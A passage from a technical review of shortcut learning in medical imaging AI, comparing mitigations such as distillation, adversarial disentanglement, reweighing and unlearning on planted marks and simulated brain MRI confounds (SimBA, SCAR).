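| Chest, moving square | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| Skin, noise | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
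| Skin, fixed square | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| Skin, moving square | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.84 | 0.07 |

These large effects carried over to unmarked radiographs from a different hospital. The AUC there was 0.46 after ordinary training with noise and a perfect link, 0.73 after distillation and 0.74 after clean training.

Some of the reduction in bias seems to come from discouraging early confidence rather than from the teacher's medical knowledge. Boland and colleagues also tried removing the teacher and pushing every layer's prediction towards 50/50. For noise on radiographs, this gave a gap of 0.35, about the same as with the teacher, although the AUC was lower (0.64 against 0.69).

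The method also had two advantages that a hospital might not have. The cue was balanced across the classes in the validation images, which were used to decide when to stop training, and the teacher's images did not contain the cue. When the cue appeared in 5% of the teacher's diseased images, the student's results got noticeably worse for noise and for the fixed square, though the moving square did little harm even at 15%.

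### Disentanglement by adversarial training or dependence penalties

Disentanglement tries to separate a network's information about the disease from its information about the confounder. Müller and Berens compared several versions on three sets of flat images. In the digits, the task was to tell 0–4 from 5–9, and the confounder was line thickness, altered with software. In the chest radiographs, the confounder was the patient's sex, which occurs naturally, but the researchers selected images to strengthen its link to fluid around the lungs. In the retinal scans, the task was to find deposits called drusen, and the confounder was an added filter that suppresses a narrow band of detail to imitate acquisition noise. Label and confounder matched in 95% of training images in all three sets.

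Adversarial training gives two classifiers the same internal features. One predicts the disease and the other predicts the confounder, and the part of the network that produces the features (the encoder) minimises

L = L_disease − λL_confounder

Because of the minus sign, the encoder is trained to make the confounder hard to predict, while the confounder's classifier is still trained to predict it. In practice, a gradient reversal layer does this in one pass by leaving the features unchanged on the way forward and flipping the sign of the gradient on the way back.

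Dependence penalties work on divided features. The encoder reduces each image to four numbers, two (z₁) for predicting the disease and two (z₂) for predicting the confounder, and the loss becomes

L = ½(L_disease + L_confounder) + λD(z₁, z₂)

where D measures how much z₁ and z₂ depend on each other. One choice of D is distance correlation. It takes every pair of images in a training batch and checks whether pairs that are far apart in z₁ also tend to be far apart in z₂. Another is mutual information, which MINE (mutual information neural estimation) approximates with an extra network. That network learns to distinguish true pairs of z₁ and z₂, taken from the same image, from shuffled pairs, and the encoder trains to make this difficult.

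Müller and Berens also tried maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, which compares the distribution of z₁ with that of z₂. MMD is a poor measure of dependence because if z₁ and z₂ were identical copies, their distributions would match and the penalty would be almost zero. Consistent with this, a simple classifier could predict line thickness from the digit half of the features with 98% accuracy when they used MMD with rebalanced data.

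All these methods face a conflict when disease and sex are strongly linked in the training data. If z₁ captured the disease perfectly, it would also predict the patient's sex with 95% accuracy, because the two labels match that often. Removing all information about sex would therefore also remove information about the disease. Rebalancing resolves this conflict by showing the network the rare combinations more often, which breaks the link between the labels. The table shows the AUC on inverted test sets.

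| Method | Digits, line thickness (planted) | Chest radiographs, sex (natural) | Retinal scans, filter (planted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing alone | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Adversarial training | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| Distance correlation | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Distance correlation, rebalanced | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| MMD | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| MINE | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.97 |

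MINE is the exception because it did well without rebalancing. It took 52 minutes to train on the radiographs, compared with 3 minutes for rebalanced distance correlation. *Benchmarking Dependence Measures to Prevent Shortcut Learning in Medical Imaging* (Müller, Fay and colleagues, 2024), an earlier and smaller benchmark by the same group, suggests that MINE also reduced accuracy. On radiographs, it raised the inverted AUC from 0.46 to 0.88 but lowered the matched AUC from 0.99 to 0.94, as expected if the model stopped using a useful cue.

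The natural confounder behaved differently from the planted ones. Distance correlation without rebalancing raised the AUC by 0.14 for the retinal filter but by only 0.03 for sex. Adversarial training looked slightly better than rebalancing on the retinal scans but was 0.20 worse on the radiographs. A researcher who tested only on the planted filter could easily have picked the wrong method. But the three tasks also differ in images, disease and training settings, so the type of confounder may not explain the different results.

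Task difficulty is a plausible alternative explanation. Sex was the hardest of the three confounders to read from the features, yet it did the most damage. The fluid was also the hardest target, and a cue can improve predictions more when the disease is hard to detect. The retinal task was easy, with every method reaching an AUC of 0.98 or 0.99 on scans without the filter. Adding a cue to an easy task may therefore understate how much a network would rely on the same cue in a hard one.

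Müller and Berens also checked how much information about the confounder, sex, remained in the disease half of the features. After rebalancing alone, a simple classifier could predict sex from those features with 67% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Adding distance correlation lowered the accuracy to 54% but changed the inverted AUC for diagnosis by only 0.01.

### Marks and margins in segmentation

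*Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* found in 2024 that segmentation models, which outline organs or lesions, can learn shortcuts even though they have to place a boundary. The cues were already in the data: text and measurement crosses, called calipers, that sonographers add to ultrasound images. When the researchers digitally removed these marks from fetal ultrasound images, the overlap between the model's outlines and a doctor's, scored from 0 to 100, fell from 77.0 to 70.9 for the head and from 76.3 to 71.8 for the cervix.

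A second test avoids the objection that removing the marks could have damaged the images. In 110 screen recordings, the sonographer froze the picture and then added the marks, so the anatomy stayed the same while the marks appeared. This gives natural counterfactual pairs without an artificial cue. The model's outlines of the cervix before and after the marks were added had an overlap of 82.4. When the model was trained on images with the marks removed, the overlap was 97.0.

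The study's other shortcut came from the position of the lesions rather than from a mark. Skin lesions usually sit in the middle of the photograph, and many networks surround an image with zeros so that the output keeps its size. These zeros let the network identify pixels near the edge, which in training were nearly always healthy skin. The model therefore failed to outline lesions close to the border. Training on randomly cropped photographs, which put lesions near the edges, fixed this. Masking part of the picture could not have removed the cue, because it came from where the lesions lay and how the network handled the border. Padding and position can create the same kind of cue in a CT volume.

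### Image types in recent work

Most newer methods are still tested on flat images. Nadir, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *SpurCon*, used computer-drawn shapes, bird photographs, chest radiographs and skin photographs. The medical images had natural cues, such as tubes and other devices on the radiographs and rulers next to the skin lesions. SpurCon trains a small add-on to a frozen network so that images of the same patient and diagnosis have similar features whether or not the cue is present. Worst-group accuracy on the radiographs rose from 35.6% to 73.0%, but giving rare combinations more weight was enough to raise it to 71.0%. On skin lesions, SpurCon reached 65.0% and reweighting reached 58.6%. The test set had only 27 malignant lesions with a ruler, so if those were the worst group, the difference is less than two photographs.

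*SilverLining* (2026) cleans the images before training and points out that removing a shortcut can create a new one, a problem not limited to flat images. If software blanks out a marker that appears mainly on pneumonia images, the blank patch predicts pneumonia just as well as the marker did. SilverLining therefore applies the same pattern of corrections to every class. It reached an AUC of 0.94 on medical images with the shortcuts reversed, but improved chest radiograph classification across hospitals only from 0.72 to 0.77. The images in *Supplementary Material for SilverLining* (2026) range from 32 × 32 pixels for animals to 256 × 256 for polyps, with radiographs at 224 × 224. On the animal images, simple masking gave an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.77 for no correction and 0.87 for SilverLining.

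Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, re-tested five fixes on five datasets of flat images: synthetic squares, two sets of celebrity photographs, tissue slides and microscope images of ovarian follicles. Their test was much harsher than most. Four of the datasets each had 1,000 training and validation images in total, with only 8 training and 2 validation images for the rarest combination. With so few examples, choosing settings by validation score became unreliable.

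They also tested whether grouping images by the regions that drove the model's decisions could replace labels for the confounder. This worked almost perfectly for the brightness of a plain background. For a watermark of varying opacity, only 20% of the images assigned to one rare group belonged there, and for a person's gender the method gave no usable groups. Several of the fixes need confounder labels, which researchers have automatically when they plant the artefact themselves but often lack for natural confounders.

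### How structural confounds differ

A planted square adds something foreign to an image, but a structural confound in a volume may only change the shape of tissue that belongs there, as wider ventricles or a larger head do. This is a problem for distillation, because the teacher needs images without the cue. Researchers can select radiographs without a square, but every brain scan has some head size, so the best they can do is balance head size across the diagnoses. The balanced subset may still differ in age or scanner.

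The confounder and the disease may also affect the same anatomy. Ageing and dementia both shrink the brain, so features that respond to one will often respond to the other. Some mitigations assume no such overlap. One that Delzer and Bender tested finds the direction in a network's features that represents the confounder and removes variation along it from every image's features. They note that this preserves accuracy only if the disease lies along a roughly perpendicular direction. A corner watermark has a fair chance of meeting that condition because it covers no part of the disease, but brain shrinkage is less likely to meet it.

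Cropping is also a weaker remedy in a volume. An artificial square occupies one spot in a flat image, but the width of a head shows in most slices, so discarding the slices that reveal it would discard the brain. Skull stripping removes the head's outline but leaves the brain's, and the edge of the crop then traces the same shape. SilverLining found the same problem with blank patches, but it is harder to fix in a volume because giving every patient the same outline would mean cutting into some brains or warping them.

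A single cause can also produce several cues at once. Changing the scanner may alter noise, geometric distortion and how much of the body is covered, and in a confounded dataset all of these point to the same diagnosis. Removing one cue may then achieve little. For example, Souza and colleagues' classifier could still identify the scanning site after brightness matching. Boland and colleagues planted two artefacts together, but tied each to a different class, so the two cues were not interchangeable. When cues are interchangeable, a network may switch to another after a mitigation removes the first. Müller and Berens raise this risk, but their own tests used one known confounder at a time and were not designed to measure it.

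Brain volumes are also much larger than flat images, so fewer fit in each training batch. A digit of 28 × 28 pixels has 784 values, while a brain volume of 173 × 211 × 155 voxels has about 5.7 million. Batch size matters for penalties that compare images with one another. Müller and Berens estimated distance correlation from batches of 900 digits, which contain 404,550 pairs, and batches of 50 radiographs, which contain 1,225. If memory limited a 3D network to four volumes per batch, there would be six pairs, and with a 95% link, most batches would contain no example of the rare combinations. Distillation should be less affected, since Boland and colleagues compare student and teacher one image at a time. Their earlier version matched predictions across a batch, and they changed it because it was sensitive to which images the batch contained.

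The distinction between planted and structural confounds isn't perfectly sharp. Line thickness in the digits changes a shape without adding an object, and the retinal filter resembles a scanner effect. Researchers can also plant a structural confound, as they do in simulated brain scans.

### Whether success on planted marks transfers

Besides the flat images, Boland and colleagues tested distillation on SimBA, a set of simulated brain MRI volumes in which software deforms the anatomy in one way to represent disease and in another to act as a confounder. The confounder followed the label in 65% of cases in the training, validation and test data, so this time the method had no balanced validation set. They shrank the volumes to 96 × 96 × 96 voxels and used a small 3D network. Distillation significantly reduced the gap in true positive rate compared with ordinary training, but the gap was still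 significantly larger than for a network trained without the confounder.

This is evidence that the method can work on a subtle change of shape in three dimensions. However, it doesn't test the hardest practical step, which is getting a version of the dataset without the confounder to train the teacher. Here the teacher's data came from a simulator, and a hospital would have no way to supply the same thing.

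Delzer and Bender's comparison is closer to real data but still uses flat images. They ran the same fixes on images with a planted watermark and on the follicle images, where size is a natural structural confound because larger follicles tend to be more mature, although size is not a valid criterion for maturity. The table gives the average accuracy across the four combinations of label and confounder. The watermark results come from the version of the data in which the cue followed the label in 98% of the images in each class.

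| Fix | Watermark (planted) | Follicle size (natural) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 72.5% |
| Retrain the last layer on balanced data | 57.5% | 82.7% |
| Give more weight to the worst group | 56.3% | 79.2% |
| Flatten the confounder's direction | 65.9% | 76.6% |
| Penalise sensitivity to that direction | 68.7% | 79.8% |
| Add edited images checked by a teacher | 79.6% | 83.9% |

Adding edited images ranked first on both the watermark and follicle size. In this fix, a generative model alters each image until the classifier changes its prediction, and a teacher (here a network trained on unbiased data) picks out the edits that left the true class unchanged. Retraining the last layer ranked second from bottom on the watermark but second from top on follicle size, while flattening the confounder's direction fell from third place on the watermark to last on follicle size. So neither a good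 nor a poor result on a planted mark reliably predicted a similar result on a natural confound. However, last-layer retraining had 372 balanced images for the follicles and only 32 for the watermark, which alone may explain its improvement. The follicle test set was also small, at about 150 images.

None of these experiments applied a mitigation both to a planted mark and to a structural confound in real CT or MRI volumes, so they leave transfer to such scans untested. To test it directly, researchers could build two training sets of the same size from one collection of brain MRI scans, using the same diagnosis and 3D network for both. In the first, a planted noise pattern would follow the diagnosis in 90% of scans, with head size balanced. In the second, researchers would select patients so that head size followed the diagnosis in 90% of scans, and add no noise. They would adjust the strength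 of the noise in the first set until ordinary training lost as much AUC on the inverted test set in both cases. Otherwise, a difference between the results might only mean that one cue was easier to learn.

The same mitigation would then run on both training sets, with its settings chosen on validation data that keeps the 90% link. A suitable measure is the share of the lost performance that the mitigation restores:

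R = (A_fix − A_ordinary) / (A_reference − A_ordinary)

Each A is an AUC on the same test set, and the reference network is trained on the same number of scans with no link. For noise on chest radiographs with a perfect link, Boland and colleagues' results on the balanced test set give (0.689 − 0.489) / (0.709 − 0.489), or about 0.91. If distillation recovered 0.9 of the AUC lost to noise in brain volumes but 0.3 of the AUC lost to head size, its success on planted marks would be weak evidence of its value for anatomical confounds. Testing several mitigations would also show whether they rank in the same order for both confounds. If they did, planted marks would still be an easy way to choose between methods, even if results on them overstated how well each one works.

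## The case for simulated brain scans with known anatomical confounds

Simulated brain scans let researchers use a change in anatomy as the confounder, with the same control they would have over a planted mark. Both methods give them a copy of each volume that is identical except that it lacks the confounder.

If a mitigation narrows the gap in accuracy between men and women on real brain scans, it may have stopped the network from using sex, or it may have acted on a difference in age or scanner between the two groups. Stanley, Souza and colleagues (2023), in *Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in medical imaging AI*, argue that real datasets contain correlations that researchers do not know about or cannot separate, so a smaller gap does not show that a method corrected the true cause. They instead simulated brain scans in which they chose every source of variation.

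### How SimBA builds a brain

The tool SimBA (Simulated Bias in Artificial Medical Images) makes every volume by warping a single template, an MRI of an average brain. The template measures 173 × 211 × 155 voxels, each 1 mm across.

The deformations come from MRI scans of 50 people in a public collection. Registration software found the warp that matches each brain to the template and stored it as a velocity field, which gives every voxel a direction and a speed. Moving the voxels along the field for a fixed time produces the warp, and reversing the field undoes it. Such a warp can stretch or squeeze tissue but cannot tear it or fold it over itself.

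Principal component analysis then finds the patterns along which the 50 fields vary most. A new field is the average field plus a random mixture of these patterns:

v = v̄ + c₁u₁ + c₂u₂ + …

where v̄ is the average, each u is a pattern and each c is a randomly drawn amount. The result is a brain shape that none of the 50 people had but that stays within the normal range. Fifty fields can supply at most 49 patterns, so the simulated brains probably vary less than real ones do.

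Each simulated patient starts with a global deformation that gives the whole brain an individual shape. A second deformation, limited to one region, represents the disease. Some patients also receive a third deformation, in a different region, that represents the confounder. The local deformations are also learned from the 50 scans, so the "disease" is an unusual shape of one brain region rather than a simulated lesion.

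Random sampling could introduce an unintended confounder. If the diseased patients with the simulated confounder happened to have stronger disease deformations than those without it, a network would detect more of them even if it ignored the simulated confounder. Stanley and colleagues therefore sampled the sizes of the subject and disease deformations so that their distributions were similar across all combinations of disease and confounder status.

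### The same patients in three datasets

The experiment used 2,002 simulated patients, 1,000 with the disease and 1,002 without. The disease deformed the left insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain. The dataset had three versions. In the "near" version, the confounder deformed the left putamen, a mass of grey matter next to the insula. In the "far" version, it deformed the right postcentral gyrus, a strip of cortex on the surface of the opposite hemisphere. The third version had no confounder.

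In the near and far versions, 70% of the diseased patients and 30% of the healthy ones had the confounder. The version without a confounder kept the same group labels, although nothing in the images corresponded to them. Every patient appears in all three datasets with the same brain and the same disease, so these are counterfactual datasets, which extend the counterfactual pair to a whole study.

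Stanley and colleagues trained the same small 3D network on each version, using half of the patients for training and a quarter each for validation and testing. They repeated this with five random seeds. For each seed, the network started from the same weights on all three versions and the computations were exactly repeatable, so any difference between versions must come from the confounder. In most experiments, such a difference could also come from chance differences in training.

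Even without a confounder, the two groups differed slightly, by about one point in true positive rate. The researchers subtracted this from the gap they measured:

relative gap = (TPR with confounder − TPR without) − (the same difference in the no-confounder dataset)

where TPR is the true positive rate. They treated the false positive rate in the same way. The table shows the results of ordinary training.

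| | No confounder | Near confounder | Far confounder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 84.8% | 87.7% | 86.8% |
| True positive rate, confounder group | 85.4% | 93.9% | 89.6% |
| True positive rate, other group | 86.5% | 73.5% | 73.2% |
| False positive rate, confounder group | 15.3% | 26.8% | 19.4% |
| False positive rate, other group | 16.4% | 7.8% | 8.6% |
| Relative gap in true positive rate | – | 22.1 points | 17.4 points |
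| Relative gap in false positive rate | – | 20.3 points | 11.9 points |

(The rates for the near confounder imply a relative gap of 21.4 points rather than the published 22.1, a small inconsistency that affects none of the conclusions.)

Overall accuracy rose by almost three points when the data included the near confounder, because the test set kept the 70/30 link. But among diseased patients without the confounder, the share that the network missed rose from 14% to 26%.

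This is much stronger evidence of a shortcut than a gap in real data would be. Patient mix and disease severity were the same in all three datasets, so they cannot explain the gap. The errors also changed in the way a shortcut would cause, with more positive calls in the group where disease was common and fewer in the other.

Stanley and colleagues suggest that networks may rely less on a confounder that is farther from the disease, but the evidence is weak. The difference between the near and far gaps in false positive rate had a p value of 0.055, above the threshold of 0.005 after correction for multiple comparisons. The study also used only one region at each distance. These regions, the putamen and the postcentral gyrus, differ in size and in how much they vary between people, so one may be easier for a network to detect regardless of distance. Testing the effect of distance would require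 several regions at each distance, with deformations that are equally easy to detect.

### Reweighing

Reweighing gives each training volume a weight so that, in the weighted data, the confounder no longer predicts the label. The weights follow from the definition of independence. If P(b, d) is the share of volumes with confounder status b and label d, the weighted share is w(b, d) × P(b, d). For the two to be independent while each keeps its overall frequency, the weighted share must equal P(b) × P(d), which gives

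w(b, d) = P(b)P(d) / P(b, d)

In the SimBA datasets, about half of the patients are diseased and half have the confounder, so P(b)P(d) is 0.25 for every combination. Diseased patients with the confounder make up 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 of the data, so their weight is 0.25/0.35, or about 0.71. Diseased patients without it make up 0.15, so their weight is 0.25/0.15, or about 1.67. For healthy patients the weights are swapped, so those with the confounder get 1.67 and those without it get 0.71. After weighting, the 700 diseased patients with the confounder count as 500, and so do the 300 without it. The only change to training is that each volume's error is multiplied by its weight.

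This almost eliminated the gaps. The relative gap in true positive rate fell to 0.4 points for the near confounder and −0.8 for the far one, and the gaps in false positive rate were also below one point. Overall accuracy on the near dataset fell from 87.7% to 84.3%, close to the 84.8% that ordinary training reached without a confounder. The network no longer benefited from the shortcut, as Jones and Glocker's proof predicts for a matched test set.

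The 70/30 link is a fairly easy case for this method. Weighting makes a dataset less informative because a few volumes count for more than the rest. A standard measure of this is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which is 84% of the actual number of volumes for a 70/30 link. With a 95/5 link, the rare volumes would have a weight of 10, and the effective sample size would fall to 19%. SimBA's training set of about 1,000 volumes would contain about 25 diseased patients without the confounder, and a 3D network could easily memorise them. With a perfect link, the method could not be used because there would be no rare volumes to weight.

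### Adversarial unlearning

Unlearning is meant to remove the confounder from the network's features instead of from the training data. Stanley and colleagues used an encoder and two classifiers, as in the adversarial training that Müller and Berens tested on 2D images, but trained them in stages. In the first stage, they trained the encoder and the disease classifier in the usual way. In the second, they froze the encoder and trained the other classifier to predict the confounder.

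The last stage trains for two goals at once. The disease classifier should stay accurate, and the confounder classifier should become unsure. A "confusion loss" expresses the second goal. If q is the probability that the classifier gives to the confounder being present, the loss can take the form

L_confusion = −½ ln q − ½ ln(1 − q)

which is lowest when q is 0.5. Adjusting the encoder to lower this loss pushes it towards features from which the classifier can only guess. Gradient reversal rewards the encoder for making the confounder classifier wrong, whereas this loss rewards it for making the classifier uncertain.

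The method succeeded by its own measure, since after five passes through the data the confounder classifier was right for 47% of volumes in both the near and far datasets, no better than chance. However, for the near confounder, a relative gap of 12.2 points remained in true positive rate and a gap of 15.5 points in false positive rate. For the far confounder, the gaps were 4.6 and 3.6 points. Stanley and colleagues suggest that the features of the disease and the confounder may have been too similar to separate completely.

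The published rates show that the features still contained information about the confounder. After unlearning on the near dataset, the network diagnosed disease in about 73% of the volumes with the confounder and 33% of those without it, assuming an exact 70/30 mix. Using the network's diagnosis to guess whether the confounder is present would therefore be right for about 70% of volumes. The disease classifier uses the same features as the confounder classifier, so those features must contain at least this much information about the confounder. The 47% score means only that one classifier did not detect it, and a new classifier trained on the finished features might do better.

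Chance is also the wrong target when the disease and the confounder are correlated. The same calculation gives 63% for the reweighed network, which had almost no gap. Its diagnoses partly reveal the confounder because they are usually correct and the disease is correlated with the confounder in this dataset. With their 95% link, Müller and Berens faced the same conflict between hiding the confounder and diagnosing the disease.

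In the no-confounder dataset, the group labels matched nothing in the images, yet unlearning them lowered accuracy from 84.8% to 79.3%, and the true positive rate varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 17 points. This is probably because the labels still followed the disease in 70% of patients, so the model could predict them only from disease features, and trying to unlearn them made the diagnosis worse. The same could happen with a hospital dataset if researchers tried to remove a variable that their scans do not reveal, such as a wrongly recorded scanner model.

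Five seeds are also too few to establish how much unlearning helped. The improvement in the false positive gap had p values of 0.053 for the near confounder and 0.0625 for the far one. A two-sided rank test on five pairs cannot produce a p value below 0.0625, so no improvement could have passed the 0.005 threshold on that test.

### Separate models for each group

Another strategy is to train one network for patients with the confounder and another for those without it. Stanley and colleagues trained a network on all patients for five passes through the data, then continued training one copy on each group. Within a group, the confounder is the same for every patient, so it cannot help a network distinguish disease from health.

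With this method, the true positive rates of the two patient groups still differed by 20.6 points for the near confounder, about the same as after ordinary training, and by 19.7 points for the far one, compared with 16.3 after ordinary training. By the relative measure, it worked about as well as reweighing, with gaps of −2.3 points for the near confounder and −3.1 for the far one. But that measure compares the group models with group models trained on the dataset without a confounder, which already had a gap of 22.9 points.

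The gap arises because each network learned the disease rate of the group it trained on, which was 70% for the confounder group and 30% for the other. When a patient's insula is equally typical of disease and health, the first network should therefore give a disease probability of about 70% and the second about 30%. With a cut-off of 50%, the first network catches more disease and raises more false alarms. An ideal network that used the confounder would behave the same way, because the choice of network depends on whether the confounder is present.

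Stanley and colleagues found the cause only because they had the dataset without a confounder. They point out that researchers using real data might have attributed the same gap to another difference between the groups. A simple remedy would be to weight diseased and healthy patients equally within each group. In a balanced dataset like this one, reweighing uses the same weights.

The published rates are also enough to calculate how each network would perform with a different mix of patients. The table shows the results for the near confounder, assuming exact 70/30, 50/50 and 30/70 mixes, so the matched figures differ slightly from the measured ones.

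| Training | Actual gap in true positive rate | Matched accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Inverted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.4 points | 87.1% | 83.2% | 79.3% |
| Reweighing | −0.4 points | 84.4% | 84.6% | 84.8% |
| Unlearning | 11.2 points | 86.3% | 83.8% | 81.2% |
| Group models | 20.6 points | 87.2% | 83.4% | 79.6% |

Reweighing has the lowest accuracy on the matched mix and the highest on the other two. On the balanced mix, it beats ordinary training by only 1.4 points, even though it removed a 20-point gap, because the shortcut's two kinds of error partly cancel out. In the group without the confounder, for example, the ordinary network misses more disease but raises fewer false alarms. A balanced test set can therefore make the shortcut look minor if average accuracy is the only measure.

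### Objections to simulated anatomy

Reweighing depends on correct labels for the confounder. SimBA had one confounder, and every label was right, so the weights were certain to remove its link with the class from the training data. The remaining question was whether a 3D network trained on about 1,000 volumes would respond as the theory predicts. In a hospital dataset, both sex and scanner might be correlated with the diagnosis, and reweighing by sex alone could leave the correlation with scanner in place.

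Stanley and colleagues accept this. They suggest that reweighing worked in some earlier studies of real scans because the researchers had labelled the main source of bias, and failed in others because they had not. This is a reasonable guess, and SimBA could test it by adding a second confounder and withholding its labels, which the 2023 experiment did not do.

*Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, a 2024 survey, objects that SimBA's biases are limited to local deformations and simulated intensity artefacts, while real scans contain many interacting confounders. The 2024 journal version, *Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence*, acknowledges that real data are more complex but states that the simulator can also vary overall brain shape and patient mix. Its stated purpose is to test methods under fully controlled conditions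 before anyone draws conclusions from real data.

*Where, why, and how is bias learned in medical image analysis models?* (2024), a follow-up study, partly answers the objection about single confounders by using synthetic brain MRI with both shape and intensity confounders. When several confounders were present, the intensity ones influenced shortcut learning more than the shape ones. If this holds for real scans, and the training data contain both a scanner difference and an anatomical one, researchers may not detect a network's use of the anatomy until they remove the scanner difference. The study also found that a network's features could strongly encode a confounder without the network using it as a shortcut.

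Some simplifications that neither side discusses make SimBA easier than a real dataset. The disease and the confounder deform different regions, and the simulator samples the two deformations separately. In real brains, ageing and dementia shrink much of the same tissue. Every volume in the main experiment also takes its brightness and noise from one template, so the data contain no differences between scanners. The confounder is local, whereas real confounders such as head size and scan coverage affect almost the whole volume.

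The experiment used only one network design, with five layers of small 3D filters. It combines nearby voxels first and distant ones later, which could by itself make a near confounder more influential than a far one. Stanley and colleagues propose repeating the comparison with vision transformers, which can relate distant parts of an image from the first layer.

The groups are also invented, since no known population is distinguished by a deformed left putamen. Stanley and colleagues chose not to imitate real patient groups because the features that separate those groups are complex and partly unknown, which would bring back the uncertainty that simulation was meant to remove. In the journal version, they acknowledge that the results are unlikely to apply directly to models built on real data.

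These objections weaken the positive results more than the negative ones. Reweighing worked in an easy test but could still fail on real scans with several unlabelled confounders. Unlearning left a large gap even with a single, perfectly labelled confounder and a moderate link, and messier data seems unlikely to help. But this applies only to the version that Stanley and colleagues tested. Five passes may have been too few, since the stopping rule depended partly on the confounder classifier's misleading score.

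Experiments on SimBA have also not shown which mitigation is best. When Boland and colleagues tested distillation on about 4,300 SimBA volumes, they compared it only with ordinary training on data with and without the confounder. Reweighing might have closed the gap just as well, without needing a teacher model or clean scans. The gaps in the two studies are not comparable, because Boland and colleagues used a 65% link and measured the gap between patients who fit the training correlation and patients who went against it.

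### Segmentation with a deformed caudate

Danaee, Gaillochet and colleagues (2026) later used SimBA to study segmentation in *Exploring Entropy-based Active Learning for Fair Brain Segmentation*. They trained a 3D network to outline the left caudate, a curved structure beside the brain's fluid-filled ventricles. They made two datasets of 312 volumes. In each, half of the patients had an extra deformation of the caudate. The deformation was on average twice as large in the "strong" dataset as in the "weak" one. The table gives Dice scores, which measure how closely the network's outlines matched the true ones, with 1 being perfect overlap.

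| Training volumes | Strong, deformed | Strong, normal | Weak, deformed | Weak, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63 deformed and 63 normal | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 126 deformed | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 126 normal | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.91 |

Training only on deformed brains gave the most equal results, which Danaee and colleagues attribute to robust learning from the harder group. In the strong dataset, though, the deformed group gained only 0.01 over mixed training, while the normal group lost 0.05. Most of the improvement in equality therefore came from worse outlines for the normal group. The test set had only 15 patients in each group, so small differences could be due to chance.

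The study's main subject was active learning, in which software repeatedly chooses the unlabelled scans that an expert should outline next. A common rule is to choose the scans on which the network is most uncertain. Danaee and colleagues measured uncertainty only around the caudate and multiplied it by a weight for each group:

w_g = exp(z_g) / Σ exp(z_j)

where z_g is the number of standard deviations by which the group's average Dice score falls below the overall average. If one group is half a standard deviation below average and the other half a standard deviation above, their weights are about 0.73 and 0.27. The software then tends to choose scans from the group with worse outlines.

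By the end of the strong-dataset experiment, the disparity between groups was 0.018 with this rule and 0.069 when scans were chosen by their uncertainty across the whole volume, a 75% reduction. In the weak dataset, the reduction was 86%. These reductions look large partly because whole-volume uncertainty was the worst of the four rules and kept choosing normal brains. Measuring uncertainty around the caudate without group weights was a close second, so focusing on that region accounts for much of the improvement.

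These results show unequal performance more than shortcut learning. There was no diagnosis for the deformation to predict, and the poor score on deformed brains after training only on normal ones is a case of distribution shift. Danaee and colleagues suggest that mixed training encourages "shortcut learning", meaning that the network fits the easiest and most frequent patterns first. But the two groups were equally frequent here, and the results do not show which cue, if any, the network used in place of the caudate's true boundary.

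One argument for simulated data is that testing a fair segmentation method on real scans requires a dataset with a known disparity and reference outlines that are equally accurate for both groups. Automatic outlines may carry the same bias as the network, and expert outlines are scarce. In SimBA, the software that deforms the brain can deform the reference outline in the same way, so the true boundary is known for every patient.

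### SCAR and control over volume

SimBA's deformations change a region's shape but don't set its size, so effects such as ventricles growing with age are hard to simulate. *A Neuroimaging Simulation Framework for Developing and Evaluating Causal AI* (Libert-Scott, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) adds this control with a tool called SCAR (Simulated CAusal Representations in synthetic medical images). The user writes a causal model that links variables such as age to the volumes of chosen brain regions, and SCAR generates synthetic brain images that follow it.

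In the simplest case, one variable A affects one region. SCAR calculates a factor d for each patient and multiplies the region's original volume V₀ by it:

d = αA + ε, and V_target = d × V₀

where α sets the strength of the effect and ε is random noise. The software then pushes the region's boundary outwards or inwards. The push is strongest at the boundary and fades to nothing within a narrow band on either side, which limits the effect on the rest of the brain. After each attempt, SCAR measures the new volume and adjusts the size of the push until the volume matches the target.

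Libert-Scott and colleagues tested this on five brain regions, with 1,000 simulated patients. The average error ranged from 0.30% for the left lateral ventricle to 2.66% for the right amygdala, a much smaller structure. Unintended changes elsewhere in the brain ranged from 0.03 to 0.40 ml.

SCAR could improve tests of fixes for shortcut learning. A researcher could make age enlarge the ventricles and also raise the chance of disease, with a separate disease effect in the hippocampus. Varying α would show how large an anatomical effect must be before a network relies on it. The researcher could also simulate the same patient at two ages to get a counterfactual pair, since nobody can cleanly edit age out of a real scan. SCAR would still not reproduce a real disease, because Libert-Scott and colleagues chose their variables arbitrarily and prioritized causal control over biological completeness.

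So far, however, they have used SCAR only to test causal discovery, in which software tries to infer from data which variables affect which. They did not train a diagnostic network or test a mitigation. The five discovery methods could not read images, so their input was a table of regional volumes. When one variable affected one region, all five found the true link but also reported false ones. NOTEARS and DAGMA, the most accurate, each reported one false link, and the PC algorithm, the least accurate, reported ten. When two variables affected the same region, NOTEARS and DAGMA found only one of the two true links.

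Libert-Scott and colleagues attribute these errors to the fixed space inside the skull. When one region grows, others must shrink, so regional volumes are correlated even when only one region responds to the variable. NOTEARS and DAGMA produced a false link to a region next to the target that had changed in the opposite direction. Something similar may have happened in SimBA's near dataset, where deforming the putamen could have shifted the neighbouring insula. The confounder would then have altered the disease region itself, which might help explain why unlearning removed less of the near gap than of the far one.

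## The case for real scans sorted to contain a known correlation

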